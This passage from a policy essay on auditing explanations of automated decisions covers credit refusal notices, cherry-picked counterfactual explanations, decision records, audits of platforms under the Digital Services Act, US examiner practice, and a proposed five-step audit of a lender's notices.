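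Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, work out how much data such comparisons need. Their auditor, who could be a regulator or a group of applicants pooling their letters, has a random sample of cases with the decision and explanation for each, but can't run the model on any others. Each explanation is a simple rule that is supposed to hold for everyone whose file falls within a certain range. For example, the bank might say it refuses people with balances above $5,000 and at least three recent enquiries. The auditor finds the other applicants in the sample who fit the rule and checks whether the bank refused them too. The auditor uses these checks to estimate how many of the explanations are wrong too often for the people they cover.

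The number of cases an auditor needs is roughly inversely proportional to the share of the population that the narrowest explanation covers. If a rule covers one applicant in 20, a sample of 10,000 will contain about 500 people to check it against, but if it covers one in a million, the sample will probably contain nobody else it applies to. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for any auditor with too few cases, there is some model and set of explanations for which the auditor's estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. They also give a method that works once there are enough cases.

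Explanations of complex models tend to be narrow, because a simple rule is accurate only over a small range. In one constructed example, an explanation is either wrong for at least a sixth of the people it covers or covers at most a share of

$$3^{\,1-d}$$

of the population, where *d* is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that is about one person in 1.2 billion. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that applicants who pool their letters can never guarantee that a company's explanations are trustworthy.

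This result concerns the worst case and is much less discouraging for simple models. The paper acknowledges that an auditor can check rules like the one about balances and enquiries when a model has few inputs, as the bank's does. The result also doesn't cover SHAP, whose numbers don't indicate which other people the explanation applies to. Even where the check is possible, a company can pass it with a rule that is accurate but misleading.

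### Queries to the model

An auditor who can submit files to the model can invent applicants who fit a rule instead of waiting for real ones, even if the rule covers only one person in a million. If the model follows the rule for all of 300 invented files, exceptions are probably rarer than one in 100, however narrow the rule is. The invented files have to resemble those of real applicants, or the result may not hold for real people.

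With queries, an auditor can also rerun a decision with only the named factors, or without them, and check whether the suggested change leads to approval. If a company vouches that its model is simple or that an explanation holds for similar files, as Günther and colleagues suggest, the auditor can use queries to look for exceptions.

### Selective explanations

A company can give a true explanation and withhold a more revealing one. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) imagine a woman whose lender says it would have approved her if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. That is true, but the model would also have approved her if she had been a man. The lender claims to prefer explanations with the fewest changes, so by its own criterion it should have given her the one about gender.

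Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if the company's models and explanation methods could have produced another one that the company's real criterion ranks higher. They then ask what an auditor could detect, depending on how much the auditor knows about how the company generates its explanations.

Detection is practically impossible for an auditor who has only the explanations, because almost any explanation could be the best one under some model and some criterion. The exception is when the auditor knows that the model is simple, since some sets of explanations couldn't have come from a simple model.

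Knowing part of the procedure is only of limited help to an auditor, because many programs that search for counterfactuals make random choices and can give a different answer each time. Using a dataset of US census records, Hinns and colleagues compared ordinary runs with runs that never suggested changing a sensitive characteristic. In 25 of 100 paired runs, the restricted explanations needed fewer changes on average, although the restriction would be expected to make them worse. An auditor therefore can't detect selection just by scoring the explanations for quality.

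An auditor who has the full code and settings can rerun the procedure and check whether the reported explanation ranks first. Whether this check exposes a problem depends on the criterion and the number of cases. When the stated criterion was closeness to the person's file, ten cases were enough to expose the selection. When it was the fewest changes, none of the first ten cases revealed a problem, but eight of the first 100 did. At that rate, an auditor would miss the problem about 43% of the time by checking ten random cases, and less than 2% of the time by checking 50.

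Even with full access, an auditor can't tell what else the company tried. The company may have looked at several explanations, picked the one it liked, and then adopted a respectable criterion that ranks that explanation first. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the method, the criterion and the random settings in advance, preferably through a common standard for each industry.

For the woman in their example, resubmitting her file with only the sex changed would show that the model treats men differently, without the auditor having to prove selection. Bordt and colleagues recommend this kind of direct testing, and it works whatever the lender wrote to her. But it finds only what the auditor thinks to test, and a model that never sees an applicant's sex may still use something closely related to it.

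### What a decision record has to keep

Queries show what the model does now, but a notice describes a decision the company has already made. Since then the company may have retrained its model, moved its pass mark or corrected the applicant's file, so the auditor needs a record of all three from the time of the decision.

Brandes calls a record sufficient if it is true and lets a reader explain the decision, see its limits, reproduce it and challenge it. The reader may use only the record and the documents it cites. Brandes derives ten questions from these uses. The table applies them to the card applicant's refusal and shows how many of the 25 platform statements fully answered each question, on the more lenient reading.

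| Question | What the bank could record | Platform statements with a full answer |
|---|---|---|
| What was claimed, and by whom? | Her application, which claims that she qualifies | 7 |
| Why did it need deciding? | Her file alone doesn't show whether she would repay | 0 |
| On what material? | Her credit file as it stood that day | 7 |
| Who or what decided? | The scoring model, with its version number | 25 |
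| Under which rule, applied how? | 667 points minus 40 and 15, against a pass mark of 640 | 7 |
| What was the result, and how far does it extend? | Refusal of this card on this application | 25 |
| What does the result not establish? | That she would be refused other products | 0 |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | The balances and enquiries on file are correct | 1 |
| Can someone work it out again? | Yes, with the file, model version and pass mark | 0 |
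| How can she challenge it? | By reporting an error to the bank's review team | 0 |

The last zero is partly due to the database form, which has no field for appeals.

Software can check whether a record has the right form, but a person has to judge whether the answers are specific enough to use. Brandes' record format accepted a record in which all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were empty. The five example records supplied with the format passed every automated check, although they all gave the same generic instructions for challenging a decision. Software can find such repetition only by comparing records.

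Neither software nor a careful reader can tell whether a record is true from the record alone, so an auditor would have to compare it with something the decision-maker didn't write. Brandes rewrote one invented record to turn a disputed decision into a unanimous one, and it still passed every check. Brandes also cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues falsifying records. In one case, records were changed in bulk before an audit and changed back afterwards.

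*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents, describes safeguards for the records that auditors use. Automatic logging keeps the system from controlling what goes into its own record. Digital signatures and outside witnesses stop the operator from altering it later, and a technical guarantee of the record's origin makes it harder to fabricate. Without such safeguards, even an auditor appointed by a regulator gets the lowest grade for independence if they rely on the company's own logs and use its model for the audit.

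### Evidence that another company holds

The company that must explain a decision may not have the evidence. Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, settings or thresholds behind a particular result. The supplier may also have updated the model since.

Lenders commonly buy scores from a credit bureau. A lender can record the score and its own pass mark, but these show only that the score was too low, not why. To find out why, an auditor would also need the bureau's model and the data it used when it calculated the score. Lenders could require bureaus by contract to keep old versions of their models and rerun them on request.

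An auditor also needs companies to keep the evidence long enough. Regulation B requires US creditors to keep consumer applications and the notices they sent for 25 months. Article 26 of the AI Act will generally require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Disputes can last longer than either period, and the woman who complained about SCHUFA was still waiting for a sufficient explanation after seven years.

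### What official auditors check now

The EU already requires yearly audits that cover explanation notices, but only for very large online platforms and search engines. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examines the first 19 audit reports under the Digital Services Act. The platforms choose and pay their auditors, and most auditors relied heavily on the platforms' own documents and processes. The auditors still found significant errors in nearly every platform's transparency disclosures. But they had no common benchmarks, and few systematically compared the platforms' transparency reports with the public database. According to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), the platforms defined some of the benchmarks.

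In *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), the accounting firm BDO examined X's compliance between August 2024 and June 2025. It found that X's templates for statements of reasons were "clear and specific, following the benchmark as provided by X", and that software filled them in from the moderation system. BDO also inspected material sent to a user and confirmed that it contained the required items. It concluded that X had complied with the duty to give reasons. The steps it lists don't include rerunning a decision or asking users what they had learned.

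BDO's overall opinion on X was negative because it couldn't assess ten of the provisions while the European Commission was investigating them. X had used a different auditor the year before. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) notes that the earlier firm's report was relatively critical, and that the other platforms kept their auditors. This doesn't prove why X switched, but an auditor who depends on the company for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.

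The accounting firm KPMG (2026), which also carries out these audits, reports that 79% of conclusions were positive in the second year, up from 72% in the first. These figures cover every duty in the Act, so the increase doesn't show that explanations improved.

US examiners have come closer to testing whether reasons are accurate. CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes car-loan companies that used machine-learning models, some with more than 1,000 inputs. The companies had not checked that their method of choosing reasons gave accurate results, and the examiners ordered them to test and validate it. The companies submitted validation reports, which the examiners were still reviewing in January 2025. Validating the method would not make the notices informative, because an accurate method can still produce a reason like "length of residence".

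No regulator or standards body appears to have begun measuring how informative notices are to the people who receive them, and no rule adopted in 2026 appears to require it.

### A feasible audit

An audit of a lender's notices could combine tests that already exist, in five steps:

1. **Sample.** The auditor draws 300 refusals at random, including people who never complained. If 1% of all the lender's notices gave a false reason, a sample of this size would miss every one of them only about 5% of the time. Refusals by hand, like those at Earnest, need a separate sample.
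2. **Reproduce.** The auditor reruns each decision with the original data, model version and pass mark. If the result differs, or the lender can't supply these, nobody can verify the notice.
3. **Recompute the reasons.** Using a ranking method and comparison group fixed in advance, the auditor works out the reasons and compares them with the notice. The auditor also reruns the decision with only the named factors, and then without them.
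4. **Compare matched pairs.** The auditor makes two copies of a file that differ only in the cause of the refusal, such as high balances in one and missed payments in the other, and has the lender's software write a notice for each. If the notices give the same reason, they are generic. Where a language model writes the notices, the auditor needs several from each file to see how much the wording varies by chance.
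5. **Plant errors.** The auditor adds a false entry to copies of some files and gives readers the resulting notices. Other readers look for the same errors without a notice.

The last step doesn't need many readers. In the earlier example with 20 entries, if readers searched as methodically as the example assumes, about 15 in each group would usually be enough to show that a broad but correct phrase shortens the search. Real readers won't search that methodically, so a few dozen per group would be safer.

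Regulators could already require most of this. Article 58 of the GDPR lets data protection authorities demand information, carry out audits, and get access to personal data and the equipment that processes it. These powers cover the notices, files and logs, and probably let an authority run the model too. The CFPB's orders to the car-loan companies show that US examiners can make lenders test their own methods. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must give their auditors the access they need. A regulator can recruit readers without any special power, as long as it removes identifying details from the files.

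Regulators have no passing score for these tests. Giving a false reason already violates US credit law, but no law specifies how quickly a reader should be able to find a planted error, or what share of notices must account for the refusal. A regulator could publish the results and compare lenders, but it would probably need a new rule or a court ruling before it could punish a lender for a low score.

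### Objections

Such an audit would cost small firms proportionately more, because the auditor needs about 300 cases to find rare errors whether the lender refuses 2,000 people a year or two million. But small lenders often buy their scores and software, so an auditor could test a supplier's product once for all its customers and then check only how each lender uses it. A lender that scores applicants with a points table could recompute the reasons it gave at almost no cost. Lawmakers could also exempt small firms, as the EU did when it limited yearly platform audits to the largest services.

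Trade secrets are a weaker objection to an audit than to a detailed notice, because the auditor can inspect the model in confidence and publish only the results. Zornetta notes that under the Digital Services Act, confidentiality must not hinder the audit. But too much secrecy about the audit itself would defeat its purpose. For example, the public version of BDO's report hides details of what the auditor inspected, so readers can't judge how thorough the audit was.

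Applicants also learn nothing from an audit that would help them game the model, but a lender might have to write more detailed notices to pass, and those could help them. Detailed notices are riskier in fraud detection, where someone who learns which signal exposed them can avoid it and continue the fraud. For such systems, the auditor could test a full confidential explanation for accuracy and accept a less detailed notice to the user.

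Companies will also write notices to pass the test. A regulator would sometimes want this, since a notice that helps readers find planted errors should help applicants find real ones. But a company could improve only the notices for cases it expects the auditor to choose. Publishing the ranking method in advance makes the audit more predictable, but the auditor can keep the sample and the planted errors secret.

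For the first three steps, the auditor should use notices that the company sent before it knew about the audit. The auditor could then ask some applicants for the letters they received and compare those letters with the company's copies.
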